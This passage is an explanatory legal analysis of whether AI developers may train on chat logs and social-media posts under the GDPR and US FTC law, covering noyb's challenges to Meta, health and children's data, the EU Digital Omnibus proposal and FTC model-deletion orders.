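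The balance depends largely on what Ruth could reasonably expect. She typed in private to get a draft. If the developer told her plainly, before she started, that it trains on chats and that people may read them, and gave her an easy way to refuse, it would have a decent case for using the email with the personal details removed. Its case would be poor if it explained this only on a help page. The Board also counts some safeguards in a developer's favour, including giving people time to object before their data is used and letting them opt out without giving a reason.

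A developer has an obvious legitimate interest in using the thumbs-up to learn which answers people like. But if it only wants to compare two versions of its model, it can count the clicks without keeping any text. Training on the rating requires Ruth's request and the rated answer but rarely the rest of the chat, so collecting the whole chat would probably fail the necessity step.

Ruth chose to click the thumb icon, so she can hardly object that the developer learned her opinion of the draft. She had much less reason to expect the click to share the whole conversation. If she had already opted out of training, the developer would be in an even weaker position, because it would be treating the click as a withdrawal of her objection.

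Consent would be a better basis for taking the rest. People who rate an answer are already paying attention, so ratings are probably the easiest interaction data to get valid consent for.

### Challenges to Meta's training

The privacy group noyb, founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter in May 2025. The group demanded an opt-in system and threatened to seek an injunction covering the whole EU. Schrems argued that the Court of Justice had already rejected legitimate interest as a basis for Meta's targeted advertising, so Meta could hardly use it to take "all data for AI training". He also suggested that more than 400 million European users might each claim €500, which would come to €200 billion. That total assumes that every user claims and that courts award each the same amount.

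A Meta spokesperson told Brussels Signal (2025) that noyb was "wrong on the facts and the law" and that users had a clear way to object at any time.

The comparison with advertising only partly helps noyb. Targeted advertising uses a person's data to influence that same person, while training mostly extracts general patterns from many people's data. But a company can delete an advertising profile, and it can't easily remove someone's posts from a trained model. The advertising ruling shows that a commercial interest isn't enough by itself, but it doesn't settle whether users' interests override a company's interest in training.

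Regulators also disagreed. Shortly before the start date, Hamburg's data protection commissioner opened urgent proceedings to keep Meta from training on Germans' data for at least three months, Taylor Wessing reported. Meta still began on schedule.

In June 2025 an Amsterdam court temporarily banned Meta from using one user's data because he had clearly objected and the use would be irreversible, according to Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms*. The judges couldn't see why Meta was resisting, since it had told the Dutch regulator that it would respect objections. They didn't rule on whether the training itself was lawful.

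In August, a court in the German state of Schleswig-Holstein rejected an emergency application by SOMI, a Dutch foundation, because it lacked urgency, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court rejected emergency application by Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie*. Meta had been training for 11 weeks by then. The argument that training is irreversible is more helpful to someone who gets to court before it starts than to someone whose data is already in the model.

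All three courts were deciding on temporary measures. After the Cologne ruling, noyb pointed out that an applicant has to prove much more for this kind of injunction than in an ordinary case, so Meta could still lose an ordinary case. noyb's register of collective actions, which includes a June 2026 case against a credit agency, still lists the one over Meta's AI training as "Planned".

### Health data and children

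The GDPR prohibits using information about a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, among other things, unless a separate exception applies. Legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions, so passing the three steps isn't enough for this data. The exceptions most relevant to training apply when the person has given explicit consent or has clearly made the data public.

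If someone announces their own diabetes in a public post, Meta can argue that they made the information public, but it can't argue this if a cousin announced it. The Cologne court drew on case law about search engines and held that the ban on using a third party's sensitive data takes effect only once that person asks for its removal. This makes training practical, but it protects only people who know that somebody has written about them.

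Austria's Supreme Court was much stricter in a December 2025 ruling on a case Schrems had brought over advertising. Meta argued that it didn't collect sensitive data on purpose and couldn't technically separate it from other data. The court rejected both defences and required explicit opt-in consent, according to JURIST's *Austria supreme court rules Meta’s personalized ads unlawful* (2025). If courts apply the same reasoning to training, developers can't defend themselves by saying their filters are imperfect.

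That would be a serious problem for chatbots, because people often tell them about illness. Suppose that 1% of 100 million chats mention somebody's health and a filter catches 95% of those chats. The other 50,000 would go into the training data, although nobody had made the health information in them public.

In the balancing step, the GDPR requires companies to give particular weight to a child's interests. Meta's exclusion of under-18 accounts helped its case in Cologne, but it doesn't cover adults' public posts about children, such as a mother's posts about her son's school troubles. The court accepted that some children's data would be included this way. The same mother might describe those troubles to a chatbot at much greater length, so a developer that excludes teenagers' accounts would still have to find information about children in adults' chats.

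### People who never saw a settings page

Ruth's father can't use the right to object because he doesn't know there is anything to object to. Meta's objection form had a similar gap, since the company told people who objected that it might still use information other users had posted about them.

The GDPR requires a company that gets a person's data from someone else to inform that person, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. A chatbot company has no address for Ruth's father. To find one, it would have to work out who he is, which would intrude on his privacy more than the data use it was notifying him about. In practice, removing his details before training protects him better than a notice would.

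The law is clearer about Ruth. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in EDPS v SRB, a case about an EU banking authority that had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a failed bank. The authority replaced their names with codes and passed the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without having told the people who wrote them. It argued that Deloitte couldn't identify anyone, but the court held that the duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data, and depends on whether that organisation itself can identify them.

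Constantin applies this to the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI had users' accounts when it collected the chats, so it can't justify leaving users uninformed by showing that a contractor wouldn't recognise them. The case concerned a separate regulation for EU institutions, but the regulation's wording on these points closely follows the GDPR's. A company that strips every name from a chat before sharing it can therefore still break the law if it didn't tell the user who would receive the chat.

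### The Digital Omnibus

The EU may soon write AI training into the GDPR. The European Commission proposed this in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, the proposal also included greater transparency and an unconditional right to object.

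The EU's data protection authorities replied in February 2026 that the article was unnecessary, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. If lawmakers kept it, the authorities wanted clearer rules on the balancing test and the right to object. In April the member states opposed the article, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the matter as closed. But Ireland, which held the Council's presidency that autumn, proposed a text that favoured AI companies, according to a leaked document described in noyb's *KI* (2026).

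On 21 October the member states agreed on their position, which the presidency announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), the position keeps the idea that companies may train on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest. It also includes a narrow exception for sensitive data. A company may not collect such data deliberately, but some may remain in the training set by accident. A company that finds sensitive data there must delete it or, where that isn't technically possible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

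It is debatable whether health details in chats would count as accidental. A developer that trains on news articles may come across an occasional diagnosis without looking for one, but a chatbot company knows that its users ask about symptoms every day.

noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the text a "digital expropriation" and argues that AI companies' interests would automatically override people's rights. KIberblick reads it less drastically. The article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interest, and the balancing step is part of that rule. If KIberblick is right, the change would mostly confirm what companies already do. But a judge weighing Ruth's privacy against a developer's interest might well give that interest more weight once lawmakers had singled out AI for special mention.

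noyb has a stronger point about the right to object. The Council's text refers to the right that the GDPR already contains, which depends on the person's particular situation and lets a company refuse if it has compelling reasons. The Commission had proposed a right with no such conditions. On this point the member states would give people less than the Commission offered, and less than Meta promised when it said it would respect objections.

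White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council also refused to narrow the definition of personal data. The Council added a rule that pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, wouldn't count as personal for an outside company that can't identify anyone from it. A firm that handles data on a developer's behalf would remain fully covered, so a contractor reading chats for OpenAI couldn't use this rule. A separate company might be able to use it if it bought coded chats to train its own model.

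Reports differ on how Germany voted. noyb wrote that Germany had supported the text, but Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that Germany voted against it along with Austria and Estonia. The German objections he describes concern cookie banners and the lack of an impact assessment, so Germany may have backed the article on AI while opposing the package.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council and the Commission. In early October its political groups were still far apart, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

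### The United States: keeping promises

The United States has no general federal law that requires a legal basis for using personal data. The main federal limit on such use is a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A company must therefore keep any promise not to train on chats, but it has much more freedom if it never made one.

In February 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that they could break the law if they started using people's data for AI training and told them only through a quiet, retroactive change to their terms or privacy policy. The warning created no new rule, but the FTC had acted on the same principle since 2004, when it charged Gateway Learning, an educational publisher, with renting out customers' details that it had collected under a promise not to share them.

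Anthropic's 2025 pop-up mostly avoided both faults, though resumed chats are a weak point because their earlier messages may have been written when Anthropic promised not to train on them. Meta was openly retroactive, using posts going back to the day a person joined. Whether that would count as deceptive in the United States depends on what Meta's terms had said over the years, but in Europe Meta had to justify it regardless of its terms.

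The FTC has also made companies delete models. In 2021 it accused Everalbum, a photo storage app, of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete the photos and the models it had trained on them. In 2022 the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to destroy algorithms built on data that its diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission.

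Deleting a model takes away what the company gained, which a small fine doesn't. European regulators can also order deletion, which the EDPB lists among the measures available when a developer has trained a model unlawfully. But these American cases involved a photo app and a diet app. A regulator would find it much harder to order the deletion of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use, particularly if the unlawful data was a small part of its training data.

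Private lawsuits fill some of the gap, including the two class actions over ChatGPT users' conversations and children's data. Plaintiffs often struggle to show what a company trained on. In January 2025 a LinkedIn customer sued the company, alleging that it had trained AI on private messages, and dropped the case within days after LinkedIn denied this.

In another case, filed in August 2025, Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, sued the company, which transcribes online meetings. He alleged that Otter had recorded a call he took part in and used such recordings to train its software. He relied partly on California's wiretapping law, which generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree to a recording. That law may help people whose own words end up in someone else's account, but it wouldn't help Ruth's father, who took no part in the conversation about his illness.
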